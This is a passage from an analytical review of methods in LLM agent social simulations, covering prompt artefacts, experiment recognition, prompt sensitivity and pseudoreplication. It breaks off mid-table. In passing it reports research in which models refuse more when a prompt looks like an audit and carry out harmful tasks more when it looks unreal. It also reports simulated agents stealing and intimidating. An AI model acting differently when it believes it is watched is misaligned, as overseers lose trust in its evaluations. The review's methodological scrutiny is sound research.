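*The PIMMUR Principles* reports the result as t(17) = 4.35 with P = 0.011, but these two numbers don't match. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the instruction had no effect, and a t of 4.35 with 17 degrees of freedom should give a P of about 0.0004. The printed P seems to come from the test described in the methods section, which treats the two sets of 18 runs as independent. Applying that test to the published averages and spreads gives a t of about 2.7 and a P of 0.011. The printed t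 fits a paired test, which matches each run with its counterpart. The error is harmless because the drop passes the usual threshold of 0.05 on either test.

The auditors' result is better supported than their description of it. They write that belief convergence "largely collapsed" and call the reported bias an artefact of the prompt, but a third of the agents still believed a story that only two had started with. The instruction therefore accounts for much of the spread, but not all of it.

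The other experiment was a telephone game, in which 15 agents passed a message along a chain. A different group, also led by a Liu, had told the agents to pass it on "as accurately as possible". The auditors ran 100 chains with that instruction, 100 without it, and 100 in which they told agents to be as inaccurate as possible. Without the instruction, the message lost its meaning significantly faster. Here the original prompt had hidden a behaviour instead of creating one, so a reader who finds a loaded instruction can't assume that the true effect is smaller than the reported one. In Emergence World, the reminders that theft is illegal may have reduced the number of thefts.

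The auditors also claim that agents with no instruction did no better than agents told to be inaccurate. That claim is weak because it rests on a P value of 0.079, which narrowly misses the significance threshold and doesn't show that the two groups are the same. The estimated difference was 0.044, four times the 0.011 that the auditors accept as a real effect in the other comparison. The two numbers may not be on the same scale, since one could describe the speed of the decline and the other its starting point, but the auditors don't explain this. A larger experiment might well find that the uninstructed agents were more accurate.

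Both reproductions used versions of GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. Newer models may handle a stray instruction differently, for better or worse.

### Demand characteristics in human experiments

Psychologists encountered the same problem decades ago. They use the psychiatrist Martin Orne's term "demand characteristics" for cues that tell participants what result the experimenter expects. In a 1962 paper, Orne described giving volunteers page after page of sums and telling them to tear each finished page into at least 32 pieces. The volunteers continued for hours, and many assumed that the task was a test of endurance. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites an earlier study in which Orne found the expected effect only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. A language model trained to follow instructions is likely to comply at least as readily as Orne's participants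 did.

The best-known human parallel to the violent towns is the Stanford Prison Experiment. In 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo put male students into a mock prison, some as guards and some as prisoners, and stopped the planned two-week study after six days because the guards had become abusive. Textbooks long presented it as proof that ordinary people turn cruel when they have power over others. Thibault Le Texier went through the archives and interviewed 15 participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the experimenters had given the guards precise instructions for treating the prisoners, and had not told the guards that they were subjects too. In one recording, the student who played the warden presses a reluctant guard to be tougher.

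By Zimbardo's own account, some guards were inventively cruel, while others did small favours for the prisoners. The experimenters' coaching can't explain that difference, just as the shared prompt can't explain the gap between the Claude and Gemini towns. But because of the coaching, nobody can tell how much cruelty the role of guard alone would have produced.

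## Did the models recognise the experiment they were in?

A model can recognise an experiment even from a neutral prompt. Language models learn from text that includes psychology textbooks and accounts of famous experiments with their results. An agent in a well-known set-up may therefore reproduce the textbook result, and the log can look just as it would if the agents had influenced one another. The same can happen with people. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1991 study in which economics students were more likely to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

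In this section, recognition means only that a model can name an experiment and its expected result from the instructions. Being able to do this may not change how the model behaves.

### How often can models name the experiment?

In their audit, the PIMMUR researchers gave six frontier models the instructions from the published studies and asked each model to infer what the simulation was about and what result was expected. Three language models marked the answers. A correct answer had to name the social phenomenon and describe how it works. The six models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases, but the rate varied greatly with the kind of study.

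| Kind of study | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Bargaining games | 95.2% |
| Public goods games | 91.2% |
| Conformity and peer influence | 83.9% |
| Opinion dynamics | 65.6% |
| Negotiation | 54.3% |
| Open-ended societies | 25.0% |

The last row covers at most ten studies, so the 25% is rough. The low rate makes sense because a simulated town has no textbook result for a model to name. This test doesn't measure whether a model treats the whole situation as a test or a game, which is a separate worry in a town like Emergence World. Treating it that way could raise or lower crime. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) cites research in which models refused more when a prompt looked like an audit, and carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when it looked unreal.

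The 65.2% also measures what models can do when asked to guess, and nobody asks them during an ordinary run. Some of the prompts practically state the answer, such as the fake-news prompt that told agents to show confirmation bias, so a correct guess doesn't always require memory of the literature.

The auditors' pilot review found a recognition rate of 50.8% with older models such as GPT-4o. They take the rise as a sign that the problem gets worse as models improve. That is plausible, but the pilot covered 39 papers chosen by a different search, and it kept only papers that explicitly compared simulations with human behaviour. Running the older models on the 576 studies would show how much of the rise is due to the models.

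### Does recognition change what a model does?

Bose's experiment comes closest to answering this question, because it keeps the task the same and changes only whether the prompt names the experiment. One of the tasks was Solomon Asch's conformity test. In the original, a participant judges which of three lines matches a fourth, after several actors have given the same wrong answer. About a third of participants go along with the actors. Bose wrote the wrong answers of five scripted peers into a transcript and asked a model for its own answer. He described the task as a replication of Asch in half of the prompts and as a routine group task in the other half.

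OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed in 120 trials without the label, but conformed in 83.3% of trials with it. When it conformed, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead. In a version that replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols, the label raised conformity from zero to 39.2%. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, with or without the label.

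Other effects didn't depend on the label. Anchoring is the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. The anchor made no difference when gpt-oss-120B estimated real quantities whose values it could recall, but for invented quantities the model more or less repeated the anchor, whether or not the prompt mentioned anchoring. Bose points out that this may be reasonable when the anchor is the only information available.

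The label had a very large effect on one model in one task and no effect in other cases. A model's ability to name an experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether its behaviour is an artefact.

However, Bose's prompt named the experiment instead of leaving the model to recognise it, and the model may have read "Asch conformity experiment" as an instruction to conform. A false label would help to separate this explanation from recognition. If a model conforms less when the prompt labels the same task an anchoring study, it is probably following the label. Bose proposes this test but has not run it, and did not check whether the models could identify the unlabelled version. If they could, recognition alone did not make them conform, since none did in the textbook version without a label.

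### Three experiments with the clues removed

Three of the PIMMUR auditors' five reproductions bear on recognition, because the redesigned versions made the aim harder to guess.

**Social balance.** According to a theory by the psychologist Fritz Heider, a group of three is unbalanced if one person is friends with two who are enemies. It is balanced if all three are friends, or if two friends have a common enemy. A later version also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. Cisneros-Velarde (2024) tested whether LLM agents move towards balance. Each agent's prompt described the relationships between all three agents and asked whether its new opinion of another agent would be negative or positive. All six models in the audit recognised the theory.

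The auditors ran the experiment with Llama 3 70B, ten times from each of the 64 possible starting patterns. With the original design, 60.7% of the 640 outcomes were balanced. In the redesign, the agents had personalities, talked to one another, described their opinions in their own words and had to work out from conversation how the other two got on. With these changes, the share of balanced outcomes fell to 34.4%.

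The auditors attribute the drop mainly to unawareness. When they introduced the changes one at a time, conversation alone made almost no difference, personalities reduced balance by 14 percentage points, and hiding the aim reduced it by 26. The total drop was also 26 points, so these figures can't be added together. If the auditors tested each change on its own, hiding the aim was enough to produce the whole drop. If they added each change to the previous ones, as their phrase "incremental variants" suggests, hiding the aim contributed only the last 12 points, slightly less than half.

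Hiding the experiment's aim from the agents also kept information from them. An agent that doesn't know its two friends are enemies has no reason to drop one of them, whether or not it has heard of Heider. The agents' written reasoning partly answers this objection. In the original design, agents often cited Heider's theory when deciding whom to like. In the redesign, an agent with two friends who were enemies typically remarked on the imbalance and kept both friendships. This suggests that recognition mattered, though it doesn't show how much. A cleaner test would keep the redesign and add one sentence naming the theory.

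To measure the herd effect, Cho and colleagues (2025) told a model how many other agents had chosen each answer to a multiple-choice question and recorded how often it abandoned its own answer. The auditors repeated this with GPT-4o mini on 2,152 questions, then replaced the tally with a discussion in which scripted peers argued for a particular answer and the model had to infer what the group thought. The odds that the model changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high with the tally as with the discussion, and in some configurations the discussion eliminated the herd effect.

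The auditors call the original effect a probable artefact, but their redesign changed the social pressure as well as the clues. "Ten agents chose B" is a much clearer signal than a conversation in which people favour B. The auditors didn't test the changes separately here, so recognition is only one possible cause of the drop. The original result may also matter in practice, because if a company's software shows each agent a count of the other agents' votes, a tendency to follow the count is a weakness even if the same agents resist conforming in a discussion.

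**Network growth.** De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) let agents join a network one at a time and choose friends from a list showing how many friends each agent had. A few agents became very popular, while most had few friends. Many real networks have roughly this shape, and the usual explanation is preferential attachment, in which newcomers prefer those who are already popular.

In the redesign, the auditors hid the friend counts. Each newcomer chatted with every existing member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each, and chose up to three friends. This takes far more conversations as the network grows, so the auditors used 300 agents instead of the original 2,500, and ran the simulation five times.

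The pattern survived the redesign. In both designs, the data were compatible with a power law, in which the share of agents with k friends falls in proportion to k^−α. The estimated α was 1.90 in the original design and 2.13 in the redesign. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.37 to 0.84, so the exponents could still differ noticeably.

This result is a reason not to dismiss a study only because its design is flawed. The original study broke three of the auditors' criteria, including the one about recognition, but its main finding held up. The study's explanation for that finding is less certain. Agents in the redesign couldn't see who was popular, so they may have produced the same shape for another reason, such as choosing the friendliest personalities. Agents that joined early also had more chances to be chosen.

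### The naming-game dispute

The best-known argument about recognition concerns a much simpler society. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether agents can develop a shared convention without a leader.

In the main experiments, 24 agents played a naming game. At each step, the software paired two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each prompt included the agent's last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own score. The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a wider population, so nothing in it rewarded agreement across the group.

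Even so, with three of the four models, nearly all agents were using the same letter by the fifteenth round, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no measurable preference at the start. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias.

They then tested how easily a convention could be overturned, by adding committed agents that always used a rival letter. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that can convert everyone else. In experiments with people, it is around 25%. Among the AI agents, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already established. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48.

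Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. The first is that the rules of the naming game partly produce the convergence. When two agents choose the same word, they drop every other word from their lists, which makes another match on that word more likely.

Their second objection is data leakage, meaning that a model's training data already contained the answers to the test. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the rules resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most models identified a coordination game and said to repeat a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted that the game would converge on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that agents working out a convention would look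 the same as agents reproducing what they had read about such games.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend the built-in rule as a standard part of the game. They were studying how a whole group comes to share one word when different pairs settle on different words. On leakage, they point out that the models described a game between two players. They asked each model five times whether the opponent was one player or a population, and every answer was one player. One model recommended permanently keeping the first successful word, but this would prevent agreement across the group because other pairs would keep other words.

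Their strongest evidence is behaviour that the models could not have copied from a textbook. Committed minorities overturned conventions, although a model following a memorised script should have kept the winning letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned an established letter without any committed agents. A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), found that groups based on two models settled on "her" over "his", while groups based on two others settled on "his", despite nearly identical individual preferences. General knowledge of coordination games can't explain which word wins.

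Each side is right about a different claim. Barrie and Törnberg show that agreement by itself is poor evidence that the models worked out how to coordinate. In one test with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a successful choice 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. That habit could come from the payoffs in the prompt or from reading about games. But they don't show that recognition caused any of the choices, and they practically invited the models to name a theory in their first question. In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues make a good case that the collective bias and the tipping points are products of interaction. They go too far in suggesting that the models weren't relying on prior information at all, because a model that thinks it is in a two-player game can still use what it has read about such games. They also concede that it is hard to test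 conclusively whether a model uses what it recognises.

In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (August 2026), De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues removed the description of the game and its payoffs from the prompt. Each listening agent saw only its own list of words and a new word, and said yes or no to adding it. Groups of 150 usually still reached agreement, although one model at its least random setting did not do so before the simulation ended. This result weakens the leakage explanation, since the prompt gave the models much less to recognise. It also supports the objection about built-in convergence, because after every yes the software deleted all the other words from both agents' lists.

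Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game with newer open-weight models. He first found that agents agreed mainly because they already favoured the same names, but every agent had seen the list of names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, seven of the eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, which suggests that the agents now had to negotiate. The eighth no longer agreed reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list from the start, so this result supports their finding more than it weakens it.

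Bin Tareaf also tested for memorised results more directly, by changing a game's payoffs so that the famous result no longer made sense. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, both normally get nothing. Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 points for rejecting, so they should have rejected any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold for accepting offers correctly. Another had no threshold until the payoffs changed, and then set it where people usually do. That looks like leakage, but three models never developed a threshold at all, which looks more like a failure to respond to the game. Leakage is a greater danger here than in the naming game because the ultimatum game has a well-known human result to copy, while the naming game has no textbook answer for which letter should win.

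### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

In August 2026, the ScienceAlert story *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) brought a related experiment to a wide audience. The study first appeared as a preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024). The published version's title, as given in AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, adds "via majority following", which describes the result better.

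At the start, half of the agents supported option k and half supported option z. The software picked one agent at a time and showed it a list of all the others, described as its friends, with the option each supported. The agent then had to say which option it wanted to support. It had no memory of earlier rounds and got no reward for agreeing. The researchers swapped the two letters at random to cancel out any preference for either letter.

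De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula described nearly all of the models:

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

P is the probability that an agent chooses the first option. The group's average opinion, m, runs from −1 when everyone supports the second option to 1 when everyone supports the first. The tanh function turns m multiplied by β, which the researchers call the majority force, into a number between −1 and 1. If β is zero, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. If 60% of the others support the first option, m is 0.2, and an agent with a β of 1 chooses that option about 60% of the time. With a β of 3.75, it does so about 82% of the time, so a small lead quickly grows.

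Larger groups need a stronger majority force to reach full agreement. The force required is roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. For most models, the force also weakens as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents.

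The evidence is thinner for the largest groups. The preprint's timing results for GPT-4 Turbo include three runs with 500 agents and only one with 1,000. That one run shows that 1,000 agents can agree, but not how reliably they do. The result for Claude was inferred from how strongly single agents followed the majority.

The headline's "without anyone telling them to" is accurate, since the prompt contains no instruction to agree. But the only information it gives an agent is what the others have chosen, the same feature that the PIMMUR auditors criticised in the herd-effect study. Models identified most conformity studies in that audit, so the agents may have recognised this one too. They could also have followed the majority without recognising the experiment, because they had nothing else to go on, as with an anchor on an invented quantity. Bose's unlabelled models, which could see the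 right answer for themselves, almost never followed a wrong majority.

Öz's article is careful to explain that the experiment had no correct answer and no practical consequences, and quotes De Marzo as saying that the results show "a basic ingredient", not an ability to work together on complex tasks. De Marzo also warns that individually well-behaved agents could settle into harmful behaviour as a group "purely through conformity". The experiment makes that worth testing, but it offered the agents no harmful option. A follow-up could make one of the two options clearly worse and measure how large a majority it takes before agents choose it anyway.

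## Would the result survive different wording or a different model?

A model's behaviour can change when researchers reword or reformat its instructions without changing their meaning. This is called prompt sensitivity, and it means that even a neutral prompt for an unfamiliar experiment can produce a result that depends on the prompt's wording.

Much of the evidence on wording comes from tests with right answers. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between the worked examples in the prompt shifted accuracy by 30 percentage points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model. It also cites a study of 20 models in which paraphrasing the prompts changed how the models ranked.

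Repeating an experiment a hundred times with the same prompt can give a precise answer that holds only for that prompt. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick 20 genes from a set of borderline candidates. Some models gave nearly the same list each time they received the same prompt, but a very different list after a small change in wording.

The effect could grow in an agent society because one agent's output becomes part of another agent's prompt. If a reworded instruction makes one agent slightly ruder, its neighbours have a ruder message to answer. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures whether this happens, extending the experiments in the team's May paper on robustness audits.

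### One persona in three formats

The first experiment was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives each player's points, with player A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more in a single round whatever the other player does, but two cooperators earn more than two defectors. Ye and colleagues had agents play ten rounds with a record of earlier rounds in the prompt, and ran each condition 30 times. Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list and a small table.

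With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written as prose and 23.0% when it was written as bullet points. This drop of 75.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3) lowered each agent's score by about 1.5 points per round. The next table shows the percentage-point change in cooperation for each switch of format.

| Model | Prose to bullets | Prose to table | Bullets to table |
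|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

The effect of the format varied by model. GPT-5.2 behaved much the same with the table as with prose, while Gemini behaved the same with the table as with bullets. DeepSeek's largest shift was only 7.7 points. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only with the prose persona could have reported that its agents are almost perfectly cooperative, and someone who used only bullets could have reported that they are selfish.

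### Do the three personas mean the same thing?

Ye and colleagues describe the three personas as matched, but the prose version differs slightly from the other two. It tells the agent to adjust its strategy "to gain advantage while staying competitive", which makes competitiveness a side condition. In the bullet list, "Stay strategic and competitive" is a separate command, as prominent as maximising payoff. An agent that takes competing to mean beating its opponent has a reason to defect, so some of the drop between prose and bullets may come from this small change in emphasis.

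The comparison between bullets and table is cleaner because the four commands are identically worded. The table only adds labels, such as "Goal" beside maximising payoff and "Style" beside being competitive. Those labels might indicate to a model which command matters most, but few human readers would expect them to raise cooperation by 74 points. This is the study's best evidence that layout alone can change what agents do.

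The game may also make the agents unusually easy to sway. The prompt states the number of rounds, which allows a well-known argument for defecting throughout. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a purely selfish player defects in it. If both players expect that, cooperating in the ninth round gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But two agents that cooperate throughout earn 30 points each instead of 10. Both choices are defensible, so a slight cue could determine which one an agent makes. A persona's layout may matter much less when one option is plainly better.

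If the software can't read an agent's answer after one retry, it records a defection, so a format that produced garbled answers would make the agents look uncooperative. Ye and colleagues log these failures, which makes it easy to check whether this happened.

### Did interaction magnify the effect?

To find out, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and the fourth, Tit-for-Tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. They then compared two quantities.

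**Sensitivity (S)** is the size of the change in the average outcome when the format changes, ignoring its direction:

S = |average cooperation with format 2 − average cooperation with format 1|

For the simple programs, S is the mean of the four separate values.

**Amplification (A)** is the sensitivity when two LLM agents play each other minus the sensitivity against the programs:

A = S(two LLM agents) − S(programs)

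For GPT-5.2, changing the format from prose to bullets gives A = 0.752 − 0.271 = 0.481. The change had nearly three times as large an effect when two agents played each other as when an agent played the programs. A plausible reason is that an agent sees the other's early defection in its history and defects in response, until both are defecting. Amplification was also large for Claude (0.462) and Gemini (0.287). For DeepSeek, A was 0.013 − 0.101 = −0.088, so interaction reduced an already small effect.

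Interaction between agents can also shrink a large effect. When the researchers compared prose with the table rather than with bullets, GPT-5.2's sensitivity was 0.589 against the programs and 0.012 between two agents. Ye and colleagues report in their May paper that, against the program that always cooperates, agents with the table persona earned 2.00 more points per round than agents with the prose persona. That is the largest gap the payoffs allow, so the table agents must have defected in nearly every round and the prose agents in almost none. Yet two table agents playing each other cooperated about 97% of the time.

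Ye and colleagues made 12 such comparisons for each of the four models, covering persona format, the description of the game and the layout of the history. Interaction amplified the effect in 9 of the 48 cases, dampened it in 15 and made no detectable difference in the other 24. These counts are only a rough guide, because the comparisons overlap and the confidence intervals aren't adjusted for how many there are. But they don't support the general rule, suggested by the term "butterfly effect", that small changes grow in groups of agents.

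A also measures more than interaction, because the two prompts describe the opponent differently. An agent facing a program is told that its opponent follows a fixed policy, while an agent facing another agent is told that its opponent is a model-driven player "with the same prompt framing". A model has an obvious reason to cooperate with a near copy of itself, which could explain why the table agents exploited a program but not each other. The researchers could separate the two explanations by describing both kinds of opponent the same way.

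### Changes that mattered less

Ye and colleagues then kept the prose persona and reworded the rules. One version dropped the usual labels and described the choices as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person for personal gain. This raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, but Claude's by less than one point. Another version presented cooperation as the safer choice and defection as the riskier one, even though only a cooperator can end a round with nothing. Some effect is reasonable, because these versions change what the choice seems to be about, and people may well respond to the word "exploit" too.

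The layout of the game's history had little effect. Showing earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points. The largest differences for Claude and DeepSeek were under 3 points. Gemini's was 13.8 points, but its results varied so much between runs that this could be chance. The layout of four lines about an agent's character affected GPT-5.2's cooperation much more than the layout of the game's history did, which would have been hard to predict from the prompts alone.

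### A hundred agents on a social network

In the second experiment, 100 agents discussed the regulation of advanced AI on a simulated social network for 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed stance, from strong opposition to strong support. When activated, an agent saw recent posts from its neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Ye and colleagues tested whether agents would interact mainly with those who shared their stance, as in an echo chamber. The main measure, stance assortativity, is 1 if agents interact only with their own side, about 0 if they mix at random, and negative if they favour other sides.

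The researchers again wrote each persona in bullets and in prose. With GPT-5.2, agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions, but often replied to or reposted a different agent. Prose also weakened the echo chamber, lowering stance assortativity by 0.194 by the last round. The drop was only 0.035 for Gemini, and the differences for Claude and DeepSeek could be due to chance. Prose lowered the share of interactions within a stance group by 5.1 points for GPT-5.2 but raised it by 7.2 points for DeepSeek.

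These personas also differ in more than layout. The bullet version gives the agent's stance as a number from −2 to 2 with a key, while the prose version states it in words, such as "strongly oppose". The effect on GPT-5.2 might come from the number rather than the bullets. A researcher could still easily have chosen either version without thinking the choice worth reporting.

A result can be sensitive to a simulation's setup without being flawed. In the May paper, Ye and colleagues also changed how often the starting network linked like-minded agents. In the network that did so least often, 46% of interactions stayed within a group, compared with about 54% in the other two. Real social networks also differ in this way, so the result helps to show where a claim about echo chambers applies. But bullet points in a prompt have no counterpart in society, so an effect that depends on them is evidence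 only about the simulation.

The settings that matter for GPT-5.2 also differ between the two papers. In May, showing agents ten posts instead of five significantly strengthened the echo chamber, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, with apparently the same settings, the number of posts made almost no difference and activity had a clear effect. The October study doesn't discuss this reversal. Only the October study corrected for multiple comparisons, which might explain why the effect of the number of posts disappeared but not why an effect of activity appeared. So even a study of robustness, with 30 runs per condition, can report small effects that don't replicate.

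### Are stronger models less sensitive?

None of the models in these experiments was among the strongest available by late 2026, and Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash belong to their makers' cheaper lines. If prompt sensitivity were disappearing as models improved, the 75-point drop would soon be irrelevant to current models.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much trivial edits to a prompt changed the influence of particular word combinations inside 50 open-source models answering multiple-choice questions. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to these edits. But most of the important influences shifted considerably even when a model's answer stayed the same, so a model that gives the same answer after one edit may still change it after another.

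Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), an engineering test on electricity grids, the most capable of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also the most sensitive to the format of the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least sensitive, but only because it got nearly everything wrong in every format, so a weak model can look robust by failing consistently.

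Both studies tested single models on questions with right answers. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) provides a closer comparison. Zúñiga Bolívar asked four newer models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategies then competed in a simulated population of 12 players, where successful attitudes spread until one took over. Zúñiga Bolívar used three prompt styles: a direct request in the language of game theory, a disguised version set in a situation such as a trade negotiation, and a version in which the model criticised and rewrote its first attempt.

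When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperation was the most common winner in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style, and neutral strategies narrowly won in the other two. The general finding therefore held when the prompt changed, but the numbers were much less stable when two-thirds of the players started out aggressive. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, aggression took over in 36% of simulations with the direct request and 60% with the disguised one. An earlier study found 36% and 41% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The disguised request changes more than the wording, so this comparison isn't a pure test of prompt sensitivity, but it gives no sign that newer models are reliably more stable.

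The more recent *Bias Cascade* (November 2026) studied social simulations with the model GLM-5.3. Paraphrasing only the instruction that sets the agents' role made the model's performance vary substantially. The evidence so far doesn't justify assuming that a new model is robust, but it is also too thin to show that the strongest models are as sensitive as GPT-5.2 was.

### A result that survived paraphrasing

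Some results do hold up, such as the drop in belief when the PIMMUR auditors deleted the confirmation-bias instruction from the fake-news experiment. Deleting any sentence might have had a similar effect, so the auditors reworded the prompts, changing about as much text as the deletion had but keeping the meaning. They then compared agents with and without the instruction again, and belief was still lower without it.

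*The PIMMUR Principles* reports an original difference of 23.3 percentage points and a difference of 16.1 points with the reworded prompts (confidence interval 8.2 to 24.1). Agents were more sceptical overall with the new wording, but the instruction still made them more likely to believe the story. The effect may have shrunk by about a third, although with 18 runs per condition the change could also be due to chance. So even an old model like GPT-3.5 can give a result that survives rewording. The finding about the growth of friendship networks also survived.

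The direction of an effect may be more robust than its size. *AfriSyCo* (2026), which measured how far an assertively worded claim sways models, found an effect in the same direction with three wordings, but the size ranged from 20.1 to 42.5 points. A headline that gave only the largest figure would overstate the effect for the other two wordings.

### What has to survive depends on the claim

In their May paper, Ye and colleagues conclude that robustness must be "measured per claim and per model", and propose a checklist called TRAILS for doing so. Their results support this conclusion. Testing only DeepSeek would have suggested that persona format hardly matters, and testing only history layout would have suggested that GPT-5.2 is fairly robust.

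An existence claim is the least sensitive to rewording. If an agent in Larkhill, the invented town, steals food under one version of a neutral prompt, the theft happened, even if no agent steals under another version. The claim that Larkhill has about four thefts per run holds only if the number stays close to four when someone rewords the prompt. A comparison between two models can hold even if both models' numbers change a lot, as long as the same model still has the higher number.

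Emergence World's best-known result, the gap in crime between the Claude and Gemini towns, is large enough that it might well survive a paraphrase of the prompt, but its size doesn't guarantee that. Changing only the persona format moved GPT-5.2 from almost constant cooperation to mostly defection. Running each town a few times with a reworded prompt would be a fairly cheap way to test whether the gap holds.

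Sensitivity to wording is a reason to doubt reassuring results as much as alarming ones. A different prompt layout might have produced thefts in the Claude town. If a model behaves well when its prompt is a paragraph and badly when it is a bullet list, the difference is a poor basis for a claim about the model's character. It is still a real fault in a product, because companies that deploy agents can't control every phrase their staff and customers write.

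## How many independent runs were there, and which were shown?

Akkil and colleagues published one Emergence World town for each choice of models. Most claims about the experiment compare whole towns, so the results leave room for chance even though the software logged 70,489 actions.

### Why thousands of actions can be one observation

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical guide for engineers, gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets and reports a million observations. If every packet came from one run with one network layout and one random seed, the researcher has a single experimental unit, observed a million times. Treating such observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. The guide advises researchers to summarise each run with one number and do the statistics on those numbers.

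Actions in a simulated town depend on one another even more than packets do, because one early punch can start a feud that shapes thousands of later actions.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose that any two of a town's n actions have a correlation of ρ. Together, the actions tell us as much about the average as this number of independent actions:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

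With 10,000 actions and a correlation of 0.01, n_eff is about 99. Doubling the log to 20,000 actions raises n_eff to only 99.5, and even a longer log can't raise it above 1/ρ, or 100. Adding a second town would double n_eff. Researchers also need several towns to estimate how much of the correlation comes from sharing a town.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether interaction changes agents that start as copies of one model. Eight copies had to divide a budget, such as $10 million in community grants, and each received one of two private briefings. In some runs, the agents talked in pairs for 30 rounds, and in others they didn't talk. Every agent took a ten-question personality test before and after.

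In the grants scenario, test answers shifted more in the runs with conversation, by 0.92 points in total across five traits, or about 0.18 points per trait. Zheng and colleagues compared the averages of eight runs with conversation and five without, and all eight were higher than any of the five. There are 1,287 ways to split 13 runs into groups of eight and five, and only the actual split produces a gap this large, so the P value is 1/1,287, or about 0.0008.

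However, agents that spent the 30 rounds writing alone showed about three-quarters of the extra shift, and the remaining difference could be due to chance (P = 0.14). The experiment is therefore better evidence for an effect of a long run than for an effect of contact with other agents. An average shift also doesn't show how alike the agents in a run became, which ρ measures.

The same study shows how much the choice of unit can matter. In a second scenario, about retraining workers, Zheng and colleagues compared a condition in which agents had briefings and conversation with one in which they had neither. Analyzing individual agents gave a P value of 0.002, while analyzing runs gave 0.0545, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The two analyses used different tests, which may explain part of the gap.

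### Did Claude agents learn crime from bad company?

In Emergence World, the choice of unit matters most for the blog post's claim that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The news site Verdict reported that Claude agents complied in their own town but turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town. It quoted a statement that called this loss of predictability "particularly concerning".

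The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three offences in 8,168 actions, all by Kade. The ten agents in the Claude town committed none. If the agents around them made no difference and all 12 Claude agents were equally active, the chance that all three offences would fall in the mixed town depends on what counts as one observation.

| Unit | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
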